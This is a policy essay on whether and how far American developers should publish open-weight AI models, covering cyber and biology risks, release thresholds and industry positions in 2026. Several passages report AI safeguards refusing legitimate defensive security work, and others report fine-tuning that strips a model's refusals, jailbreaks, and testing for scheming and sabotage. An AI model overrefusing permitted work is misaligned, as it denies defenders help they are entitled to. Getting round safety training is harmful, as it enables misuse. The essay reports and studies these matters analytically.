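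Closed developers can also fix part of the problem by giving defenders versions that refuse less. OpenAI admits in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and it offers approved defenders looser access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised version, responded to 95 percent of advanced security requests in testing, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 percent. The version in the lower of two access tiers responded to only 2 percent, so a defender would need the higher tier.

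Approval also takes time that a company under attack may not have. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted programme only after the intrusion. Even with approval, a defender has to send sensitive logs to another company. Hugging Face recommends having a tested local model ready before an emergency, but writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The attack supports the signatories' point that closed models are not inherently safe, because no open model helped cause it. But the closed models that caused it were running without their usual safeguards, and anyone could create similar conditions with downloaded weights. If OpenAI had published the prototype, others could have deliberately run the same kind of attack against many targets at once. The incident is a strong argument for having open models available to investigators, and an equally strong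 one against publishing a model as capable as the attacker.

### Whether open weights favour defenders

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues more broadly that AI safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", and that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. An open model may find a flaw in a hospital's software within minutes, but someone still has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break medical equipment and install it. Small firms with no security staff face much the same problem.

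The lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face also helps attackers. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the test. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, against about $85 with comparable closed models. Low prices help defenders too, but the price of running a model is probably not the main obstacle to a hospital defending itself.

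Z.ai presents its models as an "open shield". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports the company's claim that they have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over a thousand of them critical or high in severity, including some in the widely used Linux kernel. Repairing any of these flaws makes other people safer. The same article reports that researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Neither example shows how often open models help defenders or attackers. Nor does Hugging Face's success, which was one investigation by a company with unusual expertise in AI and enough computing power to run a very large model.

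The answer may depend mainly on timing. The open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open one reaching it, gives defenders with access to closed models a chance to find and repair flaws first. AISI put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Publishing weights at the frontier would reduce it to zero. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI accepts R Street's premise that the capability will spread, calls worldwide availability almost certain, and asks whether democratic countries can turn a temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage.

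The company's president, Brockman, warned in *The Defender’s Window* in August that the next capable open model, by which he meant GLM-5.3, would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He has an interest in people preferring closed models, and some test results were milder than his warning. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 could not run code of its own choosing on any of 41 tasks that involved attacking hardened software. The best closed models, with safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. The result is reassuring about Kimi K3 because it was so far behind the closed models, so it is no reason to publish one of them.

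### How capable an American open model has to be

The arguments for American open models require very different levels of capability.

| Reason for an American open model | How capable it has to be |
|---|---|
| Businesses want to keep their data private and avoid relying on one supplier | Good enough for their work |
| Investigators need a model that will not refuse them | Able to analyse an attack, as GLM-5.2 was |
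| Users abroad need an alternative to Chinese models | About equal to the best Chinese open model |
| Defenders need to find flaws before attackers do | About equal to the best model attackers can use |
| Nobody should have to rent the most capable AI from a few companies | Equal to the closed frontier |

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues for frontier-level releases on safety grounds. He says American researchers have the talent and computing power to develop better ways of removing dangerous abilities from open models, and that new releases would spread those methods around the world. He also expects Washington and Beijing to agree on safety standards more easily if the standards would cover open models from both countries, because China might otherwise see an American proposal as an attempt to cripple its industry. Hedlin wants the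 government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety.

His diplomatic argument requires American open models comparable to the Chinese ones, which are less capable than the best closed models. His technical argument depends on methods that are much less suited to cybersecurity than to biology. The payments could raise or lower release thresholds. They would reward companies for staying below a dangerous level if the safety test were strict, but for racing on performance if it were loose.

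Defenders' need to match attackers is a weaker reason to release frontier models than it first appears. Criminals can download the best open model but have to get around the safeguards on closed ones, so a company that publishes a frontier model raises the level that defenders have to match. People do defeat those safeguards, and The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request in models from xAI and Google. But a closed developer can fix a jailbreak once it learns of one, and it can give defenders the stronger model without publishing it.

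Only the argument about dependence requires open weights at the frontier, and its strength depends on how far open models trail closed ones. If they trail by six months, a customer who refuses to rent a closed model can still use one as good as the best available six months ago. That delay matters little for most office work, but it could be a serious problem for a scientist or a security team if capabilities keep jumping as they did in 2026.

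Some supporters of open models accept this sacrifice. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, wants a strong American open ecosystem but calls targeted controls "necessary for frontier capability". In Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose giving leading companies antitrust protection to cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American releases, which now come as surprises, but they would still have to rent the newest models.

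## The compromise of leading in open models below the dangerous level

One compromise is for American developers to publish the best open models in the world, provided those models are not dangerous, and keep anything more capable closed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) anticipated this position in *Beyond the Binary*, a year before the debate over Kimi K3. They wrote that the United States might encourage open weights up to certain capability thresholds and protect the most advanced models as national security assets.

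The position has two versions. In the fixed version, a developer publishes models without dangerous capabilities and withholds the rest, wherever the frontier is. In the relative version, open models stay some months behind the best closed ones, whatever those can do. The relative version is stricter at first, because it holds open models back even when nobody thinks the frontier is dangerous. But if open models have to trail by six months, the relative version becomes the looser one six months after closed models cross the dangerous level, when it begins to allow releases that the fixed version forbids.

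### Amodei's fixed version

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the fixed version in a statement on the company's website on July 27, 2026. Some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, and much of the industry had signed the letter in favour of open weights. Anthropic had not signed, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied ever advocating one. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost only the computing power needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

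Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This fear has little to do with open weights. He thinks the most dangerous model may be a secret one, given only to the Chinese army for use in drones and to the Ministry of State Security for surveillance and repression.

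His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may well be worse than closed ones for these risks, because a developer can hardly monitor them and cannot withdraw them. Biology is his main example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines.

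A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would address neither fear, in Amodei's view, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asks for three other policies:

1. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop the smuggling that gets around existing controls.
2. It should deter industrial-scale distillation, meaning the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
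3. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

The third request comes closest to a release threshold, but Amodei names no capability level and does not say what should happen to an open model that fails. Presumably its developer would keep the weights private until it could remove the danger. Amodei suggests this may be possible, citing research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that might make open models safer.

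He also does not offer to publish an open model. His statement covers only the part of the compromise about which models people may release. The compromise also requires an American open model good enough to lead, which would have to come from another company.

### Lambert's relative version

Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, argues for the relative version in an essay on Kimi K3 for his newsletter, Interconnects. He estimates that K3 cut open-weight models' lag behind closed ones from 6–9 months to 3–5. He wants open models to stay slightly behind, a gap he calls "our natural buffer". While the gap lasts, people can study each new ability in models that a company still controls, before anyone can download a model that has it.

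Lambert is less worried than Amodei about the models of mid-2026. He thinks the harm would have been relatively minor if Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Mythos in July. He admits that this is a hard opinion to hold, because few public cybersecurity evaluations exist and he trusts many people at Anthropic. But he thinks it would be seriously risky to publish the weights of a model that is alone at the frontier, as Mythos was when Anthropic announced it in April.

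The two judgements are consistent only if the danger of a release depends on circumstances outside the model. Mythos was no weaker in July, but by then other companies had strong models, and selected organisations had used Mythos for three months to look for flaws in their software.

It is hard to tell whether three months was enough. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser and written working exploits without human guidance. Lambert does not estimate how many of those flaws defenders had fixed. The intrusion at Hugging Face the same month is some evidence against him, since it showed what frontier models can do without their usual safeguards.

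Lambert does not want a law to enforce the buffer. He thinks bans on open models would fail because companies around the world can train them, and that bans would leave American defenders using restricted models while attackers used Chinese ones. Heavy regulation might also convince people that they no longer need to prepare, even though it would only slightly delay the same abilities. Without a legal limit, the buffer exists only because developers of open models have not caught up, and it would disappear if they did.

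### How the relative limit rises

Lambert does not say how many months behind is enough. The table below shows when three possible delays would allow the release of an open model as capable as each of three closed models from 2026. The last of these is Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that Brockman considered it a "generational leap".

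| Closed model | Open equivalent allowed after 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first model rated High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 | January 2027 |
| Astra, rated Critical in cybersecurity, September 2026 | December 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 |

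With a three-month delay, a company could have published a model equal to Astra starting on December 3, 2026. OpenAI went from its first High rating in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in seven months, and the relative limit rises from High to Critical just as fast, but after the delay. A longer delay moves the dates back but doesn't permanently rule out any level of danger.

The delay helps only if defenders can finish their work in that time. Software companies can fix many known flaws within a few months, although their customers may be slow to install the fixes. But a model that is good at finding flaws will keep finding new ones, so it doesn't become safe just because it is nine months old. If Amodei is right that defence against a new pathogen takes years, a delay of several months is almost useless in biology.

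A slower frontier would slow the relative limit too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. If only the closed companies did so, Chinese developers would use the time to catch up, and the buffer would shrink. Lambert describes how cheap open models reduce closed companies' profits, leaving them less to spend on their next models, which might also slow the frontier. He doesn't expect the effect to be strong enough to stop OpenAI or Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies.

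### When a model can lead and stay below the limit

The fixed version has a firm limit but depends on a condition that American companies do not control. Let *C* be the danger score of the best Chinese open model, *A* the score of the American model, and *D* the highest score that the fixed rule allows. If usefulness and danger rise together, an American company that wants to lead without breaking the rule needs

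*C* < *A* ≤ *D*.

American open models can lead while staying below the dangerous level (*D*) only if the best Chinese open model (*C*) is also below it. The table uses an invented 0-to-100 scale, with a fixed limit of 60, to show what happens as the gap between *C* and *D* closes. For comparison, it includes a relative rule that requires open models to score at least 20 points below the best closed model.

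| | Gap open | Gap narrow | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese open model | 40 | 56 | 62 |
| Best closed model | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| American scores that lead and respect the fixed limit | 41 to 60 | 57 to 60 | None |
| Relative limit | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| American scores that lead and respect the relative limit | 41 to 50 | 57 to 60 | 63 to 70 |

When there is a gap between the Chinese model's score and the fixed limit, an American company could publish a model that scores 50, which would beat the Chinese model by 10 points and stay 10 points below the limit. When the gap closes, no model can both lead and comply with the fixed rule. The relative rule still allows a leading model, but only because its limit has risen to 70, which is 10 points above the level that the fixed rule treats as dangerous.

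When tests are imprecise, an American company can no longer be sure of both leading and staying within the limit once the Chinese model gets close to it. Suppose the Chinese model's score is known exactly, but the American company's test of its own model can be wrong by 3 points either way. To be sure its model is no higher than the limit of 60, the company needs a test result of 57 or less. To be sure of beating a Chinese model at 56, it needs a result of at least 60. No result meets both requirements, so the company must risk either crossing the limit or failing to lead. If the Chinese model were at 40, any result from 44 to 57 would meet both.

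Whether the gap is open today depends on which level counts as dangerous. AISI estimates that open models trail by four to seven months in cybersecurity. At that lag, they would match OpenAI's first High-rated model between June and September 2026 and Astra between January and April 2027. These dates are rough, because AISI's tests do not correspond to OpenAI's definitions and the lag may change. Still, they suggest that a fixed limit at High leaves little or no room to lead in cybersecurity, while a limit at Critical leaves room for a few more months.

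The position in biology is less clear. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Anthropic had flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An updated version of DeepSeek's open R1 outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. This is weak evidence about weapons, since a model can be better at mathematics and coding without knowing more about pathogens. But it shows how quickly a Chinese company could publish a model with general abilities comparable to those of one that an American company thought needed extra protection.

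### What could keep the gap open

Amodei's first two requests would help by slowing Chinese developers. He argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the frontier. The White House has gone further and accused Moonshot of large-scale theft from American companies, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

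Lambert thinks that distillation contributed relatively little to Kimi K3. He gives more credit to Moonshot's engineers, who estimate that K3's design and training methods make scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2. Chinese companies also have fewer customers to serve, so they can use a larger share of their limited computing power for training. If he is right, a crackdown on distillation would slow them less than Amodei expects.

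But even a large delay would not keep the gap open permanently, because the condition requires Chinese open models to stay below a fixed level, and a slow developer still reaches it eventually. The gap can last only if Chinese companies do not publish models above that level. Mandatory testing is the only one of Amodei's requests that could prevent them from doing so, and he accepts that the testing would have to be global, with the Chinese Communist Party's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit from it too.

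In the week Moonshot unveiled K3, however, Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI and its spread around the world in a speech at the World AI Conference. Lambert infers that the Chinese government sees no meaningful risk in current models and would act if it measured one. If so, Chinese officials might agree to a limit in principle but set it much higher than American companies do.

Removing hazardous material from the training data might let an American model beat a Chinese one on usefulness while scoring lower on danger. Thinking Machines, an American startup that publishes open models, is studying this approach. Its hypothesis is that some dangerous abilities do not emerge from general intelligence alone. In biology, much of the relevant knowledge consists of particular protocols, conditions and results, which a model learns from particular documents. Thinking Machines treats the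 hypothesis as an open question, since a capable model might work out what the developer removed. Coding and hacking skills overlap, so the hypothesis is less likely to hold in cybersecurity, where the gap is probably also narrower.

### Who would draw the line

The Manhattan Institute proposes giving the leading AI companies antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled open releases, each subject to an independent risk evaluation. The companies are asking Congress for protection because they want to work together against security threats, including theft and distillation, and competitors that cooperate closely risk breaking antitrust law. According to the Institute, fear of distillation is also one reason these companies do not publish even their older models.

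The independent evaluators would apply the line, and a company could not approve its own model. Congress could move the line by changing the terms of the protection. A company could also escape the obligation by giving up the protection, so the bargain holds only while the company values cooperation more than keeping its weights private. The schedule creates some pressure on evaluators, because businesses that have planned around a release will be unhappy if it is blocked. If evaluators compared each model with those already available, the line would become relative. To keep it fixed, Congress would have to tell them to test against a set level of danger.

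Özcan and colleagues of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose tiers of access. Most models would remain open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could let only vetted researchers download it, much as the medical database UK Biobank does with patient data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running experiments without access to the weights. Some models might never be safe enough for any open tier.

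Government AI safety institutes would set these limits with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Özcan and colleagues suggest copying the scientific advisory board of the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, or pairing the institutes with intelligence agencies that hold classified information about threats. The tiers could change as safeguards improve. Better ways of tracing a model's use, for example, might reduce the danger enough to justify openly releasing a more capable one. A relative rule, by contrast, would raise the limit when someone else built a stronger model, even if the danger had not fallen.

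In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for publishing gpt-oss on the grounds that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. They object that this test was "based on a moving target" and had no outside oversight. Their own plan relies on safety institutes, which generally advise and cannot forbid a release. The institutes also have different priorities, and holding back a model in one country does little good if a company elsewhere publishes an equivalent. The plan would also give vetted researchers restricted access to some models, but a single leaked copy would turn a restricted release into an open one.

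Thinking Machines has a plan that a developer could adopt without any new law. The company would first offer a new model on its own servers to a limited group, then to the public under monitoring. It could also let customers fine-tune the model there without handing over the weights. It would publish the weights last, if at all. At each stage the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supported. Under this plan, the developer sets the threshold for release and can change it. It may decide that a model it once held back has become safe to publish because defences have improved or because rivals have published something similar. Thinking Machines promises a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping. When it published its first model, Inkling, it relied mainly on a relative test of whether the release would add material risk beyond existing open models.

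In Hedlin's plan, the government would write safety and performance criteria and pay developers only when they deliver a model that meets them. It would take no shares in the companies. The criteria would set the line, so officials could move it by editing them, and might come under pressure to do so if no American model qualified while a Chinese one was taking the market. Hedlin also suggests that closed companies sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their outputs. This might suit the compromise well, since the seller could filter out dangerous material. It would also help American open models keep up with Chinese ones that have benefited from distillation without permission.

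### OpenAI's position in July 2026

OpenAI's public stance on open weights changed within a week. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. An OpenAI spokesperson called openness part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that the company had not spelled out. The spokesperson said Chinese progress showed that the government needed a way to evaluate new models quickly and get the most powerful tools to cyber defenders, but that it was "not an argument against openness".

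The next day journalists asked Brockman about a possible ban on Chinese open models. He told them that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose the ban (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). OpenAI had not signed the industry letter when it came out on July 24. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that he was glad to see support for open weights, according to the newsletter The State of AI. OpenAI signed the letter over the weekend.

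OpenAI had moved from warning about open models to opposing premature restrictions on them. Both positions fit the compromise, and neither commits the company to publishing anything more capable than before. By August, Brockman was again warning about the next Chinese open model. The change therefore concerned what Washington should forbid, and it is not evidence that OpenAI raised its own release threshold. Forlini suggests that the company may have worried that officials would decide which models it could offer, since it had needed to work "very closely with the government" before launching GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

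### Whether the line serves closed companies

A rule that keeps the best models closed protects the business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reports that both were preparing to go public during the July debate. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Masnick (2026) argues in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company opposes a ban in name but wants to ban everything that makes open models good.

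Amodei replies that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal", and he opposed the ban that would have protected Anthropic most directly. He also wants the same tests for closed models. But chip controls and action against distillation would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company would gain from those policies whatever his reasons for supporting them.

Over time, closed companies stand to gain more from the fixed limit than from the relative one. If open models stop at 60 while the best closed model rises from 70 to 90, the closed lead grows from 10 points to 30. Under the relative rule in the table, it could stay at 20. This assumes Chinese developers respect the limit too. If they ignore it, OpenAI and Anthropic will have to compete with strong open models anyway, and the limit will mainly hold back American startups that publish their weights.

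Closed companies have equally clear financial interests. Lambert observes that a model's makers have reasons to exaggerate its capabilities and their competitors have reasons to exaggerate its risks. He wants the government to build up evaluators independent of the companies with the most money at stake, with the urgency of Operation Warp Speed. Closed companies would still profit from a limit on open models set by these evaluators, but they could no longer choose the limit themselves.

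### Whether users would accept a weaker model

A model that stays below the limit may fail to attract users if a stronger Chinese one is free. The Manhattan Institute gives some reason for optimism, arguing that Chinese open models win largely on price. Any company with servers can offer them, from Amazon to small specialist firms, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing power. An American open model would get the same benefit, whatever its score on a danger test.

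Thinking Machines is already trying to win users through customisation rather than by beating OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Lambert rates Inkling as strong but not in the same class as Kimi K3. He expects customised open models to spread slowly as businesses build agents for their own specialised work, and thinks they may eventually matter more than closed products. But he warns that customisation can become irrelevant if closed models get too far ahead. This is a bigger problem for the fixed version, under which the gap keeps growing.

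Some customers might also choose a weaker American model because they trust it more. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones, and reports that several write less secure code depending on who the user is. A bank could reasonably decide that security matters more than a few points on a benchmark. If leadership means having the most users, an American company could lead with a weaker model even after the best Chinese open model had passed the dangerous level. Programmers are the least likely to accept a weaker model, because they quickly notice when it is worse at coding.

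## What American developers have released since DeepSeek R1

American open releases since January 2025 only partly fit the idea that competition with China is pushing developers past their own limits. If it were, American open models would keep up with the best Chinese ones, and companies would accept weaker evidence of safety with each release. American open models have become far more capable, but most still trail the best Chinese ones, and no American developer appears to have knowingly published a model above its own limit. However, the models are now closer to dangerous levels of capability, and some companies have changed how they decide what is safe to publish.

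### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is the best documented of these decisions. The company planned to publish the weights in mid-July 2025, but on July 11 Sam Altman postponed the release for more safety tests. Moonshot published Kimi K2 the same day. OpenAI released gpt-oss on August 5, about three weeks later than planned, so any pressure it felt from China did not prevent the delay.

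*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main test, worst-case fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trained its own model for misuse to see how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of the risk from a model that anyone can retrain.

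The researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained two versions to perform as well as possible, one in biology with a web browser and the other in cybersecurity using 264 challenges from hacking competitions. They compared both versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, and compared the biology version with three Chinese open models: an updated DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

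| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 1 point ahead | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Behind | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Behind | Clearly ahead |
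| Four outside biology tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Behind | Not compared |
| Five simulated computer networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

OpenAI had rated o3 below High in both fields, so it judged gpt-oss to be below High too. It accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download. But on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss without a browser.

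The margin in biology was small. In July 2025, OpenAI had started treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that can browse the web and use other tools, as High capability in biology. Even after fine-tuning, gpt-oss fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. But the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on the test of practical laboratory knowledge (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

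The margin was much wider in cybersecurity. Fine-tuning improved the score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of them. They attribute most failures to general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as wasting time or giving up too early on a promising approach. These weaknesses made gpt-oss safe, but they were unlikely to last, because they also make a model bad at ordinary programming and every developer wants to fix them.

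OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so the study probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of them. A skilled attacker might also get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, because OpenAI used small training sets and basic tools, and its hacking exercises included no unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had seen the full amount. Halving the material therefore achieved little, but removing it is a much stronger measure, so this result doesn't rule out the filtering that Thinking Machines is studying.

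OpenAI also asked outsiders for feedback, including SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### Whether the comparison moved OpenAI's limit

Wallace and colleagues write that they gave "differential harm", their term for marginal risk, more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases. Their reason is that the company can do little about an open model after publishing it. This shows that Chinese models influenced the decision, but not that they raised OpenAI's limit. The fine-tuned model was below High, so a fixed rule would have allowed the release without any comparison.

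In this case, the comparison with other open models could only have made OpenAI stricter. If gpt-oss had been far ahead of the rest while still below High, the company might have held it back. If OpenAI released a model even though it reached High, because a Chinese equivalent already existed, that would be clear evidence that its threshold had risen. Wallace and colleagues warn against drifting gradually into that position, and want developers to consider absolute risk too.

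Thinking Machines, which published Inkling on July 15, 2026, was the first American company to rely mainly on a relative test. It tested the model at least as broadly as OpenAI had tested gpt-oss. It ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge and skills, then repeated them on versions of the model trained not to refuse. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Among them, FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

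The company compared these results with those of existing open models. It also considered whether harmful abilities would be easier to use because Inkling can process images and sound or because it is easy to customise. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, partly because defenders already faced open models at or above Inkling's level.

That conclusion depended on how dangerous existing open models were, and those models had changed a great deal in eleven months. In OpenAI's study, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. By the time Thinking Machines released Inkling, people could download GLM-5.2, which was about as good at hacking as a closed Anthropic model from February 2026. OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity that same month. A company using only the relative test could therefore have found little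 added risk in publishing a model near OpenAI's High level.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) shows Inkling trailing GLM-5.2 on every reasoning and coding test it lists. On one that involves working in a computer terminal, Inkling scored 64 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 83 percent. The rule would have allowed a more dangerous model than the one the company released. Thinking Machines expects to need a different approach as its models near the frontier.

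### Meta's retreat and return

Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, three months after R1. A year later it announced its next flagship in *Introducing Muse Spark* and kept the weights private. *Life After Llama* links the change to Meta's plans for camera-equipped devices and health questions, and to its wish to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Meta had been the strongest American supporter of open weights, and it withdrew while Chinese companies led in open models, the opposite of what we would expect from the racing argument.

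Meta resumed publishing weights in August 2026, two weeks after signing the industry letter, starting with Muse Glimmer, which has only 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). Zuckerberg defended wide access to AI in *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that safety depends on a balance of power. But when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

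On October 15 Meta published Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the previous version, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta had just launched a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep closed, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). In practice Meta is following something like Lambert's buffer, publishing a model once it has stronger ones to sell.

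Meta had to change its safety case for Muse Spark when it made the weights public. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rates a version of the closed model as "moderate or lower risk" when used within Meta AI, the company's own assistant, where Meta controls the safeguards. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the open version additional safety training and that the model met the thresholds Meta's framework requires for release. The extra training is the easiest part of this safety case to undo, as OpenAI showed when it trained away nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals. Meeting the thresholds therefore matters much more, but the announcement leaves the danger scores to the model card.

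The earlier closed model's scores raise concern about biology. The table compares Muse Spark with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on three of the tests that SecureBio also ran on gpt-oss.

| Biology test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Troubleshooting in virology | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Human pathogens | 55.7 | 63.0 |

Muse Spark was ahead on molecular biology, level on virology and behind on human pathogens. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since ChatGPT Agent, so Meta may have published a model that OpenAI would have kept closed. This is far from certain, because tests of knowledge do not show whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, OpenAI has sometimes applied the High rating as a precaution, and the open model may have different biological abilities from the one Meta tested in April. Still, the comparison suggests that whether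 a model is released openly depends heavily on which company's limit applies.

The early cybersecurity results were more reassuring. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the original Muse Spark could break into some systems but could not complete a full attack. That result is a poor guide to Muse Spark Open, because Meta built the open model to be good at long software tasks, a skill that the original and gpt-oss both lacked.

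### How close American open models are to Chinese ones

Besides Meta and Thinking Machines, the New York startup Reflection AI entered the competition in October with a model called Beam. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Beam scored about the same as GLM-5.2 in Reflection's own tests. Z.ai had already replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in August.

Thinking Machines came closer to the Chinese leaders in November. Its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the new model beats Kimi K3 on three of six coding and research tests and loses on the other three. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beats Inkling 2 Small on four of the five tests for which both have scores. In the same comparison, Meta's Muse Spark Open loses to Kimi K3 on all five tests they share, although these figures come from one of Meta's competitors.

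| Model | Standing against Chinese open models | What the developer offered on safety | Reason for publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | About level, and slightly ahead in biology | Worst-case fine-tuning and outside biology tests | An American base for developers around the world |
| Inkling, July 2026 | Behind GLM-5.2 | Tests with refusals removed, and four outside testers | A base for customisation |
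| Beam, October 2026 | Level with GLM-5.2 but released after GLM-5.3 | An argument that outside inspection makes open models safer | A cheap "workhorse" for business and government |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Behind Kimi K3 | Tests under Meta's framework and extra safety training | Freedom to run an advanced model anywhere |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About level with Kimi K3 | Outside testing before publication of the weights | A base for customisation |

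This is closest to the hypothetical race in which the American company only matches its rival while the Chinese company keeps moving ahead. Since gpt-oss, the most capable downloadable models have come from Chinese developers, and American companies have been catching up. The American releases have probably added little to what a well-equipped attacker could already do.

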